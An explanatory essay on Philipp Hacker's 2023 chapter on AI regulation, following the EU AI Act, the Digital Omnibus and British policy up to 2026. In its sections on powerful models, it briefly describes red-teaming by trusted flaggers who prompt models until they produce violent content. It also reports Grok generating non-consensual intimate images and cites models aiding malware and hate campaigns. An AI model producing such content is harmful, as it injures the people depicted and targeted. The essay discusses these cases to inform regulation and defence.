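# Philipp Hacker's Survey of AI Regulation in Europe

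## The chapter and the draft law it examined, 2021 to October 2023

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. It applies across the economy, from hiring software to medical devices, and imposes stricter duties on riskier uses. The United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, instead asked its existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields. *AI Regulation in Europe* (2023), a book chapter by the German legal scholar Philipp Hacker, compares the two approaches and assesses the AI Act, whose text legislators were still negotiating.

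Hacker has held the Chair for Law and Ethics of the Digital Society at European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder) since September 2020. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), he has advised the United Nations and German and EU institutions on AI regulation. In May 2023, less than five months before the chapter, he gave the German parliament a written expert statement (*Stellungnahme*, 2023) for a hearing on generative AI.

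Hacker posted the chapter online on 6 October 2023, with a note that the final version was expected in 2024 in the *Oxford Handbook of Algorithmic Governance and the Law*, edited by Ifeoma Ajunwa and Jeremias Adams-Prassl. The handbook took longer. One of its chapters, *The political economy of AI*, is dated 24 February 2026, and another, *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law* by Engstrom and Williams, is dated 26 February 2026. The online record of Hacker's chapter still lists the final version as forthcoming and includes only the October 2023 text, so it is unconfirmed whether the chapter appeared in the handbook and whether Hacker revised it once the Act was final. The handbook is easy to confuse with *The Oxford Handbook of the Foundations and Regulation of Generative AI*, another 2026 Oxford volume, which Hacker edited with Andreas Engel, Sarah Hammer and Brent Mittelstadt.

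### The Commission's proposal

The Commission presented its draft on 21 April 2021 as a regulation, a type of EU law that binds people and companies in every member state without national legislation. In his lecture slides *Der AI Act*, the Austrian law professor Rainer Palmstorfer counts 85 articles and nine annexes and classes the draft as product safety law. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that the Commission combined prohibitions with a system of conformity assessment adapted from EU product safety rules. In a conformity assessment, a manufacturer shows before sale that a product meets the legal requirements. Toys and lifts already go through this procedure and carry the CE mark as a result.

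The Commission sorted AI into four levels of risk, mainly by what people use it for.

The draft law's top risk category was unacceptable uses, which it proposed to ban. These included live facial recognition by police in public places, although police could still use it with prior authorisation to search for a missing child, avert an imminent terrorist attack or locate a suspect in a serious crime. Those exceptions became one of the most disputed points in the law. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *KI Kompakt AI Act* (2024), a briefing on the final Act from a German network of AI experts, still lists the patchy ban among the Act's problems.

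The second level, high risk, takes up most of the draft. A typical example is software that ranks job applicants. Its provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, would have to manage risks throughout the system's life and examine the training data for possible bias. It would also have to write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and design the software so that a person could oversee it and override its results. The system would need an appropriate level of accuracy and security against attack. The provider would then carry out the conformity assessment, register the system in an EU database and keep monitoring it after sale. Providers of hiring software could do the assessment themselves, but for many physical products an independent testing organisation known as a notified body would do it. The deployer, in this case the employer using the software,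 would have fewer duties, mainly to follow the instructions and monitor the system's performance.

The next tier down covers limited-risk systems, where the main duty is transparency. A company running a customer-service chatbot would have to make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine. All other systems count as minimal risk. The maker of a spam filter, for example, would have no new duties, though the Commission encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

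The Commission proposed fines of up to €30 million or 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, for the most serious breaches, such as using a banned system.

Product safety law gave the Commission a method that companies and authorities already knew, but it is less certain how well that method suits AI. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) points to a mismatch between the Act, which covers AI as a single technology across all sectors, and its enforcement by authorities that are each responsible for a class of products. It also stresses that methods for assessing and reducing AI risks are still relatively immature. Nobody had as much experience with software that ranks applicants as inspectors have with lifts, and a duty to achieve "appropriate" accuracy means little until someone works out how to measure it. The paper proposes treating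 the Act at first as a framework for learning which measures work. That is a reasonable defence of the law in the long run, but it offers little help to companies that have to comply in the meantime.

### The Council, the Parliament and the trilogue

The Council, where ministers of the member states sit, and the directly elected European Parliament must both agree to an EU law of this kind. The Council settled its position in December 2022. It narrowed the definition of AI, which in the Commission's draft was broad enough to cover ordinary statistical software, and excluded military and national security uses from the law. It also extended a ban on social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character, to private companies as well as public authorities. Systems whose output plays only a minor part in a decision would no longer count as high-risk.

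The Parliament followed in June 2023 with a position that contained 771 amendments by Palmstorfer's count. In *Künstliche Intelligenz menschenrechtlich einhegen*, the civil-liberties organisation Humanistische Union describes them as extensive and partly an attempt to strengthen fundamental rights protection. Members voted to remove the exceptions for live facial recognition and to ban emotion recognition at work and in schools. They also wanted deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before use, and raised the maximum fine to €40 million or 7 percent of turnover. According to Humanistische Union, however, some AI companies and security agencies lobbied the EU to do without a detailed legal framework.

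The trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final text of an EU law, began in June 2023, after Parliament and Council had both adopted positions. It produced a compromise in early December. Hacker's chapter dates from October 2023, when there were three versions of the AI Act that differed widely on some of the most contested points, including facial recognition. A criticism of "the Act" from that month may therefore apply to a clause that the negotiators later dropped.

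### Why ChatGPT did not fit

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than a week before the Council adopted its position. The Commission had written its proposal a year and a half earlier, without special rules for such systems. Their arrival set off a debate about whether they needed their own rules, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter recount in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024).

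The difficulty came from how the draft assigned risk levels. Except for AI built into regulated products, a system's level depended largely on its "intended purpose", meaning the use for which the provider designed and marketed it. That works for a program built to rank job applicants, but ChatGPT has no single purpose. A teacher can use it to write a quiz, and a personnel manager can use the same software to pick the best five of fifty CVs. Only the manager's use is on the draft's high-risk list.

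Legislators could place the duties on whoever puts the model to a risky use. If a small firm built a hiring tool on OpenAI's model and sold it under its own name, the firm would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to account for the quality of training data it had never seen and could not change. Legislators could instead treat the model itself as high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring. OpenAI's burden would then be almost unlimited, since it would have to assess its model for every field on the list, from school admissions to border control, including uses that no customer would ever try.

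By October 2023 both chambers had accepted that general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models, needed their own provisions, but they disagreed about what these should contain. Gstrein and colleagues see the final rules as a shift from reactive to proactive regulation, and they doubt whether authorities can enforce them.

### The British white paper of March 2023

*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) traces the British government's argument against the EU's model to a 2022 paper from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The department presented Brexit as a chance to build a nimbler system than the EU's, and it considered the EU draft too coarse to account for how people actually use AI.

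In March 2023 the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a white paper, a statement of government policy, under the title *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It contained five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a harmful decision

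The government proposed no new statute to give these principles force and no new AI regulator. Existing regulators would interpret the principles for their own sectors and issue guidance. *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) names the Competition and Markets Authority as one of them. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) also names the Financial Conduct Authority for AI in finance and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency for medical devices that contain AI. The government kept some central tasks, such as monitoring risks across the economy, scanning for new ones and supporting sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

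The white paper also gave no fixed definition of AI. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) explains that the white paper identified adaptiveness and autonomy as two properties that make AI hard to regulate. A system that keeps learning may behave in ways its makers did not foresee, and when a system acts without step-by-step human control, it is harder to say who is responsible for the result. The government did not rule out later legislation.

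The provider of software that ranks job applicants would have to complete the high-risk procedure before selling it in the EU, but could sell it in Britain immediately. The Equality Act and data protection law would still bind the British employer, and the regulators responsible for those laws could intervene if the software discriminated. Hacker's description of the British approach as more sectoral and self-regulatory is fair if "self-regulatory" refers to the AI principles, because the older laws remained binding.

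This policy was not clearly friendlier to business. *A Comprehensive Review* argues that rules which depend so heavily on context are hard to predict, and that the uncertainty could deter the innovation the government wanted to encourage. Critics cited in *Between Innovation and Oversight* worry instead that loosely coordinated regulators will be inconsistent and will leave high-risk uses with too little oversight. Both objections are forecasts, and in October 2023 the policy was seven months old, so there was little experience to test them against.

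### The other laws an AI system must meet

The AI Act would be one of several EU laws covering AI. A program that looks for tumours in X-ray images, for example, would come under at least three other bodies of law.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of personal data. Anyone who trains an AI system on patients' scans needs a legal ground, and the conditions are stricter for health data than for most other kinds. Patients' rights include seeing the data held about them and, within limits, having it deleted. Because the GDPR applies whenever someone processes data about an identifiable person, and not only to a list of risky AI systems, it can cover even a system that poses minimal risk under the AI Act.

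Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective products, even if it was not at fault. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In September 2022 the Commission proposed new rules to settle the question and a separate directive on liability for AI.

Sector product law sets the conditions for selling particular kinds of goods. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis, and a notified body has to examine most such software before it goes on sale. The draft AI Act built on this by automatically classifying the AI in a product as high-risk if sector law already required an outside check. The examiners were to cover both sets of requirements in one procedure. The Commission hoped to spare manufacturers a second assessment, but they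 would still have to comply with two laws that different officials had written to address different dangers.

### The chapter's thesis

Hacker regards the AI Act as a pioneering law and a step in the right direction, but thinks its shortcomings could hold back the development of AI. He proposes a hybrid of the European and British approaches, with rules that can adapt quickly and safe harbours that make compliance easier. He expects that, after the negotiations, regulators will have to address toxic content, the environmental costs of AI, and hybrid threats, in which hostile states or groups combine means such as cyberattacks and disinformation. His most urgent demand is for immediate work on protocols to regulate who gets access to the strongest models, including those that developers might release openly. He expects the Act to need further refinement, and cooperation beyond Europe, to keep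 up with the technology.

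## Combining the European and British approaches, 2023 to 2026

Hacker's proposed hybrid keeps the EU's binding law. He also calls for agility and safe harbours, which the British model can provide more easily because a regulator can revise its guidance in months, while an amendment to an EU regulation has to pass both Parliament and Council.

He became more specific after the trilogue ended in a political deal on 8 December 2023. Two days later, in his *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), he welcomed binding rights for citizens to complain and to receive explanations of AI decisions, whereas the British white paper offered redress only as a non-binding principle. He also welcomed the Commission's new power to approve codes of practice and closer alignment with sector law, though he wanted to see the final text on alignment first.

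Under what lawyers call regulated self-regulation, legislators set the duty, industry and outside experts write a code that turns it into practical steps, and a public authority approves the code. The Commission can then give the code "general validity", so that it counts throughout the EU. Hacker expected such codes to make vague terms concrete and to create safe harbours that would keep companies and talent in Europe.

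He did not want companies to regulate themselves everywhere. He called self-regulation "inefficient and dangerous" for the large models on which other firms build their products, because fixing a fault once in the model is cheaper than fixing it in a thousand products. In *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) were similarly divided about the British approach. They thought that regulators who know a field could fit the rules to it, but feared that the government's enthusiasm for innovation would weaken the checks.

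### How a safe harbour works

Suppose a company with twelve employees sells software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but sets no figure for it, or for how much bias is too much. The company could measure how often the software agrees with experienced recruiters, or how often it picks people who later do well in the job. It could compare the results for men and women in several ways that give different answers. If it chooses badly, it may find out only when an authority opens an investigation.

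A harmonised standard would settle much of this in advance. The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write one, and committees of companies, engineers and other interested groups draft it. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it gets a "presumption of conformity". The twelve-person company would run the tests in the standard, keep the results in its technical file, complete its own conformity assessment and affix the CE mark. An authority that doubted the product would then have to show what was wrong with it, whereas without the standard the company would have to prove that its own method was good enough.

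The protection covers only the requirements that the standard covers, and an authority can rebut the presumption. Even if the software meets every requirement, the authority can order the company to act if the product still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected applicant can still sue the employer for discrimination.

Standards are also voluntary. Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that companies can show compliance in other ways, so the Act can legally apply without standards. But while a large software company can afford to develop and defend its own method, a firm of twelve people probably cannot. The approved codes that Hacker praised would not help the smaller firm either, because the final Act provides for them mainly for general-purpose models. The safe harbour for a high-risk hiring tool depends on standards, which CEN and CENELEC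 did not finish in time for the original August 2026 deadline.

### The definition of AI, the high-risk list and small firms

Hacker's sharpest criticism in December 2023 concerned the definition of AI. The negotiators had borrowed it from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It covers a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Hacker objected that this describes software in general, and warned that it would make the AI Act a "Software Act". Excel's auto-sum function has an objective (adding up), an input (the numbers in the cells) and an output that can influence a decision. Only the word "infers" might exclude it. To prevent this, he wanted the law's explanatory recitals to require both independence from human intervention and a significant capacity to learn or adapt.

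The final AI Act excludes spreadsheets but does not adopt Hacker's test. A recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and describes inference as going beyond basic data processing. Under the definition, a system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to, so a hiring model that is trained once and never updated is still AI. That seems right, since such a model can discriminate as easily as one that keeps learning. Commission guidelines issued in February 2025 also exclude some simple forecasting and optimisation methods, though borderline cases remain.

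The Commission's draft treated almost any system for a listed purpose as high-risk. The negotiators softened this in the final Act by adding an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, such as software that merely converts CVs into a uniform format. The provider decides whether the exception applies and has to document its reasons. The exception never covers software that profiles people, so the applicant-ranking tool stays high-risk. The exception removes some trivial cases, but a small company now has to answer another legal question correctly before it knows which duties it has.

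Small firms received some concessions. They can use a simplified form for technical documentation and have priority access to regulatory sandboxes. They also face lower maximum fines. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. With a turnover of €2 million, the hiring-software company would risk at most €60,000. It would still bear the larger expense of testing, documenting and monitoring the product.

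### One medical device under two laws

In his December 2023 statement, Hacker warned that medical AI, credit scoring and insurance might still face double or conflicting rules. One example is the program that looks for tumours in X-ray images.

The program helps doctors make diagnoses, so it is normally a medical device of class IIa or higher. A notified body has to assess devices in those classes, and heise online's *AI regulation* explains that this also makes the program high-risk under the AI Act. Its manufacturer therefore has duties under both medical device law and the AI Act on quality management, risk management, technical documentation and monitoring after sale.

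Much of this work overlaps, but the two laws differ in what they protect. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, the manufacturer weighs the program's risks against its clinical benefit. The AI Act also covers fundamental rights and has its own rules on training data, automatic logging and human oversight. If the program finds tumours less reliably in one ethnic group, the manufacturer might still show a clear benefit for patients overall. Under the AI Act, the manufacturer would also have to examine whether its training images represented that group adequately and take steps to correct the bias.

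The final Act retains the draft's single assessment and lets the manufacturer keep one technical file for both laws. But the notified body needs expertise in both, and such bodies were already short of capacity. In a December 2024 study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, Hacker warned that contradictory requirements and an overstretched approval system could slow the adoption of AI for diagnosing cancer. According to reframe[Tech], the foundation's project on algorithms, he found a better model in banking. Banks that comply with existing EU rules on their internal organisation thereby meet most of the AI Act's quality management requirement. Hacker thought the Commission and national authorities could achieve much the same in other sectors through implementing rules and guidance, without amending the Act.

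### The interviews of autumn 2025

A year later Hacker did propose reopening it. With the lawyer Robert Kilian and the organisational researcher Jana Costas, he released a white paper in October 2025 and a longer version in November. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews from September and October and a workshop with 15 participants. One interviewee answered in writing, and the other interviews lasted between 38 and 55 minutes. The interviewees came from civil society groups and from companies of all sizes, in fields including banking, healthcare, manufacturing and the car industry.

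Most supported the Act's aims. Companies liked having one European rulebook instead of 27 national ones, and some saw compliance as a competitive advantage. When applying it, however, they struggled to work out whether a system was high-risk and who in a chain of suppliers was responsible for what. They also complained of repetitive documentation, conflicting definitions and a lack of official contacts who could answer questions. The researchers recorded an "atmosphere of uncertainty and fear" and accounts of companies avoiding high-risk products or taking a calculated risk by not complying. Civil society groups feared that "simplification" would weaken the Act and wanted loopholes closed, especially for biometric surveillance.

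Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these problems are. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its network, which may have brought in companies with strong views. But civil society groups also complained about unclear duties, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

Hacker and his co-authors define simplification as clarification, not deregulation. Their proposals cover nine areas, from prohibitions to technical standards. In the short term they want clearer wording, fewer duplicate duties, adjusted deadlines and more help for small firms. In the medium term they propose a separate EU law on AI in employment, which would presumably cover the hiring tool. They also call for long-term funding so that small companies and civil society groups can take part in the process.

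Their most far-reaching proposal concerns Annex I of the Act, which lists EU product laws in two sections. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, which include medical devices, toys and, until 2026, machinery. For Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, the Commission instead has to take the AI requirements into account when it writes new rules under the sector law. Hacker and colleagues want to move from the Section A approach towards the Section B approach. The manufacturer of the X-ray program would then have one main rulebook, written by specialists in medical devices. This is also the clearest example of his hybrid, because the EU would set the general requirements and sector regulators would work out the details.

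DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry association, campaigned for the same move. It disputed the objection that Section B was never designed for this type of product law and that the move would create a legal vacuum. The objection has some merit, because no binding AI-specific duties would apply to the X-ray program until the Commission had written AI rules into the medical device law, and EU institutions have not acted quickly on any part of the Act so far.

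### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission presented its own plan on 19 November 2025. By then, many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. The head of the testing industry's association told Euronews (2025) that without these authorities, no organisation could become a notified body for AI. Caroli considers the missing authorities a bigger problem than late standards, since the Act cannot function without national enforcement.

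Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on AI in June 2026 with 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council gave its final approval at the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The most important change is the timetable. High-risk duties for stand-alone systems such as the hiring tool will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had wanted to tie the start to the availability of standards and other support, but the legislators preferred fixed dates, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Companies can plan more easily around fixed dates, but they lose the assurance that the standards will be ready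 when the duties begin.

The legislators adjusted the deadlines, as Hacker and his co-authors had asked. They also removed the overlapping rules for machinery, which is close to what the study recommended, but left medical devices under both laws. The Commission may now limit specific AI Act requirements where medical device law already imposes equivalent ones, so any relief for the X-ray program depends on how the Commission uses that power. A separate Commission proposal of 16 December 2025 would largely take medical devices out of the AI Act by amending the device law, according to Thiermann and Goehl in *EU AI Act and MDR regulate AI-enabled devices*.

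The omnibus also simplifies duties for smaller organisations, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes. It does not include the employment law that Hacker and his co-authors proposed. It also tightens some rules by banning "nudifier" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, and the use of AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the legislators missed their chance. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels mainly gained time. She thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that postponement does not fix this. For the hiring-software company she is largely right, since in December 2027 it will face mostly the same duties it would have faced in August 2026. For machinery makers the change is more than cosmetic. The delay could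 also help the small company if CEN and CENELEC use it to finish the standards, because the company would then have a safe harbour from the first day.

Others think the omnibus went too far. *The AI Omnibus*, a joint analysis by AlgorithmWatch and other European organisations, argues that the omnibus "should not have happened", because the Commission reopened the law before some of its main safeguards had begun to apply. Until the end of 2027, a job applicant rejected by biased software will have to rely on older discrimination and data protection law. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry still found the EU's wider simplification programme too slow.

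### Do codes and standards leave too much to providers?

Hacker's safe harbours rest on the assumption that the main problem is uncertainty for companies. Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung, two legal scholars, focus instead on the people AI systems affect, and argue that the Act already hands critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The EU AI Act and the Normative Challenge to Regulate Emerging Technologies* similarly criticises regulated self-regulation, and adds that the Act mixes product safety law with the protection of fundamental rights.

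The criticism fits the hiring tool well, because its provider assesses its own product. Among the stand-alone high-risk uses, only biometric systems can require assessment by a notified body. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out this weakness early on.

A good standard would partly answer this. If it prescribes how to test for differences between men and women, the provider cannot pick whichever measure makes its software look best. An authority can repeat the test, and a rejected applicant's lawyer can ask for the result. In that respect, a safe harbour leaves the provider less discretion than a bare duty to be "appropriately" accurate.

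But someone still has to decide how large a difference is acceptable, which is a political question about fairness. Standards leave that decision to technical committees, where companies can usually afford more seats than trade unions or civil rights groups. Hacker and colleagues include stakeholder representation among the issues they want to fix. An approved code has an advantage here, because the Commission answers to Parliament for approving it.

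Neither instrument shows whether a company did what it wrote in its file. Following standards can also reduce outside scrutiny. A provider of biometric identification software must go to a notified body unless it applies the harmonised standards in full, in which case it may assess itself. Hacker's safe harbours would be easier to defend if national authorities regularly inspected the companies that rely on them, but many member states were slow to set up those authorities.

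### British policy since the white paper

Britain has also moved away from its 2023 position, though more in its announcements than in its laws. After Labour won the July 2024 election, the new government promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes a shift from adapting existing rules to committing to new legislation on both harmful uses and the most powerful systems. This brought Britain's stated policy closer to Hacker's hybrid, from the opposite direction to the EU. Sector regulators would oversee most uses, and a statute would apply where he considered self-regulation dangerous.

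The statute has not followed. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. But *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), a report in Business Quarter, indicates that he wants international principles before a British bill.

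The twelve-person company can therefore still sell its hiring software in Britain without a prior AI assessment. Because of the omnibus, it can do the same in the EU until December 2027.

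## Powerful models and the risks he expected next, 2023 to 2026

Hacker wanted binding rules for the large models that other companies build their products on, but during 2023 he changed his mind about how strict they should be. In the spring he warned legislators against overburdening the developers of such models, including open-source ones. By December he wanted to ban the open release of many of these models.

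### Three layers of duties

Hacker, Engel and Mauer set out the earlier position in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023). They proposed minimum standards for all large models, formal risk management only for concrete high-risk uses, and compulsory cooperation between companies along the supply chain.

The minimum standards would cover transparency, cybersecurity, content moderation and sustainability. Developers would also have to check their training data for bias. Hacker's *Expert Testimony on Generative AI* (2023), his statement to the German parliament, gives the example of a developer who copies texts about nurses and doctors and swaps the genders in the copies, so that the model learns from as many female doctors as male ones.

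Hacker opposed making developers carry out risk management for the model as a whole. The Council's version of the Act would have required it for every possible high-risk use of a model like ChatGPT. Hacker, Engel and Mauer thought this was nearly impossible, because the right safeguards depend on who uses the model and for what. Only companies the size of Google, Meta or Microsoft could afford it, so the market would become even more concentrated.

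Hacker compared models to screws. A screw for a spaceship has to meet aerospace standards, but a screw in a DIY store does not. Similarly, parents who let ChatGPT design a birthday invitation for their five-year-old create no risk worth managing, but an employer who uses it to rank applicants does create such a risk.

If the twelve-person company that supplies the employer builds its hiring software on OpenAI's model, it needs to know something about OpenAI's training data to meet the high-risk duties. OpenAI may want to keep that information secret, especially from a possible competitor. Hacker and his co-authors would compel OpenAI to cooperate, with protections borrowed from American pretrial procedure. A court could order the smaller company to keep the information confidential, exempt some trade secrets or appoint a neutral expert to decide what OpenAI must hand over.

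The comparison with screws works well for hiring, where the harm depends on the job, the applicants and how the employer uses the ranking. It works less well for a model that can help write malware, because the danger comes from the model's own abilities and criminals who use it will not carry out a risk assessment.

By December 2023 Hacker was asking for duties aimed at this kind of danger. He called the minimum standards in the trilogue deal "extremely toothless" because they covered little beyond transparency and copyright. He wanted all foundation models to undergo red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and he kept to this demand in his January 2024 comments on the final text. He answered the objection that it would deter innovation with an estimate from The Future Society, a think tank, that compliance would cost only about 1 percent of the total cost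 of developing a fairly advanced model. His new position is partly consistent with the old one, since testers can check whether a model helps with malware or bioweapons without imagining every job it might do. But it puts part of the risk management back on the developer.

The legislators did not go as far. According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), France, Germany and Italy had opposed rules for foundation models during the trilogue, essentially to protect the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Under the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers must also document the model and inform the companies that build on it, unless the model is open and poses no systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate and red-team them, report serious incidents and keep the models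 secure, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later.

All three of Hacker's layers appear in the Act in some form, but the cooperation layer has a gap. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the original provider of an AI system has no duty to help a company that turns it into a high-risk system if the provider "clearly specified" that nobody should do so. A provider can therefore avoid the duty by including such a statement in its terms of use.

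### Toxic content

One person with a chatbot can produce thousands of hateful or false posts. Hacker, Engel and Mauer cite an experiment in which researchers used ChatGPT to create an entire hate campaign, including the code to spread it.

The EU already had a law on illegal online content, the Digital Services Act (DSA). It requires platforms to let users report illegal posts and to act on the reports, a procedure called notice and action. Platforms must prioritise reports from trusted flaggers, organisations given that status by a national authority. But the DSA covers services that store what their users provide. A chatbot writes the text itself, so Hacker and his co-authors concluded that its operator falls outside these rules. The rules on trusted flaggers also leave out closed groups on WhatsApp and Telegram, where much of the problematic content circulates.

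Hacker wanted to extend the procedure to generative AI. A trusted flagger would try prompts until the model produced, say, a call for violence against a minority, then send the prompt and the answer to the developer. The developer's engineers would have to handle that report before others, change the model or block the answer, and look for easy ways around the block. Developers of the largest models would also need a broader compliance system.

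This would give outsiders a way to force a correction, but it suits chatbots less well than platforms. A deleted post is gone from the platform, but a chatbot may give the same answer again to a slightly different prompt. Developers also cannot correct copies of an open model that people run on their own computers. Much false news is legal, so a procedure against illegal content would not cover it.

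The final Act relies on labels and contains no notice-and-action procedure. Providers must mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way, and deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest. Hacker had also asked for disclosure by professional users, though he warned that watermarks might be too easy to remove. Labels can help readers recognize a fake picture but do little for the person it depicts.

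Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced intimate images of real people without their consent on a large scale. In the June 2026 version of *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh call the case a nearly perfect example of what can go wrong when a company builds a model into a large platform. The DSA applies to X, and its strictest duties start at 45 million monthly users in the EU. The omnibus ban on "nudifier" apps now adds a rule for the tools themselves. A chatbot on its own website may still fall outside the DSA unless it counts as another kind of service, such as a search engine.

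### Environmental cost

Training a large model takes a lot of electricity, and so does answering millions of prompts a day. The Act's risk levels do not capture this energy use, because a harmless chatbot can use far more than a high-risk hiring tool.

Hacker therefore proposed a "sustainability impact assessment" for AI systems at every risk level. Before building a system, the developer would compare types of model by performance and estimated climate footprint. If a simple statistical method predicted loan defaults about as well as a large neural network, the developer would have to use the simple method. Developers would also disclose their models' greenhouse gas emissions where technically feasible.

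He thought large models could sometimes save energy, because a developer trains such a model once and many companies can then adapt it for much less energy than each would need to train its own. Rules that drive developers away from large models could therefore increase total energy use. The assessment is difficult because a shared model's footprint depends on how many companies end up using it, which nobody knows when training begins.

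The final Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document known or estimated energy consumption, with the same exemption for open models. Providers give this documentation to the authorities on request, so customers cannot use it to choose a more efficient model. The Act also does not require anyone to choose the greener of two options. Under a separate energy law, operators of larger data centres in the EU report their consumption, but by building rather than by model.

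In December 2023 Hacker welcomed the energy provisions as a first step and suggested extending the EU's Emissions Trading System, which requires companies to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, to data centres. The extension would add nothing for models trained in the United States or China, and little for models trained on European electricity, because European power stations already pay for their emissions and can pass the cost on to data centres. Energy reporting for every model sold in the EU, wherever it was trained, seems the more useful part of his programme, provided the figures become public.

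### Hybrid threats

A hostile state could use a model to write malware for an attack on a power grid and then flood social media with false reports about the blackout. The state could also attack the model itself. In his December 2023 statement, Hacker warned that weak security in a foundation model spreads down the supply chain and can open a back door into many products at once.

Hacker proposed making cybersecurity and red teaming compulsory for all foundation models, because he thought even smaller ones could help with malware or biochemical terrorism. He also called for outside experts to help red-team the largest models and for a European emergency team to respond to AI incidents. The final Act imposes its model-level security and testing duties only on systemic-risk models.

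In May 2023 Hacker listed the use of AI by malicious actors among the problems to prepare for "in the longer term". About three years later, test results made that threat hard to dismiss as speculative. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), an analysis from a Brussels think tank, reports that AI agents' success rate on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, rose from 5 to 96 percent in about two years. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview, a version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70 percent of the time. Success rates against real targets could be lower, because real targets have defenders who respond.

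### Regulated access and the computation threshold

The most urgent demand in the chapter was for protocols to regulate access to the strongest models. Hacker, Engel and Mauer had already suggested that developers should often release models in stages, at first giving access only to security researchers and selected stakeholders.

The alternative to open release is hosted access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and users send it prompts over the internet. The developer can then watch for misuse, block a user or repair a fault. If the developer instead publishes the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), anyone can download them and remove the safety measures, and the developer cannot take them back.

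In December 2023 Hacker wanted the Commission to lower the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk from 10^25 to 10^24 operations of training computation. He also recommended prohibiting the open release of models trained with around 10^23 operations, so that people could use them only through hosted access. In January 2024 he took a milder position. He still wanted the 10^24 threshold and hosted access for some models, but he noted that evidence of added danger from open models was limited.

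Anyone who knows the size of a model and of its training data can estimate the computation:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer carries out about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B from 2024, therefore needs

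6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is more than six times Hacker's threshold but below the Act's. His proposal would have required the developer to evaluate, red-team and secure the model. Under the Act, the model is not presumed to pose systemic risk, and because it is open, its developer is also exempt from most of the documentation duties.

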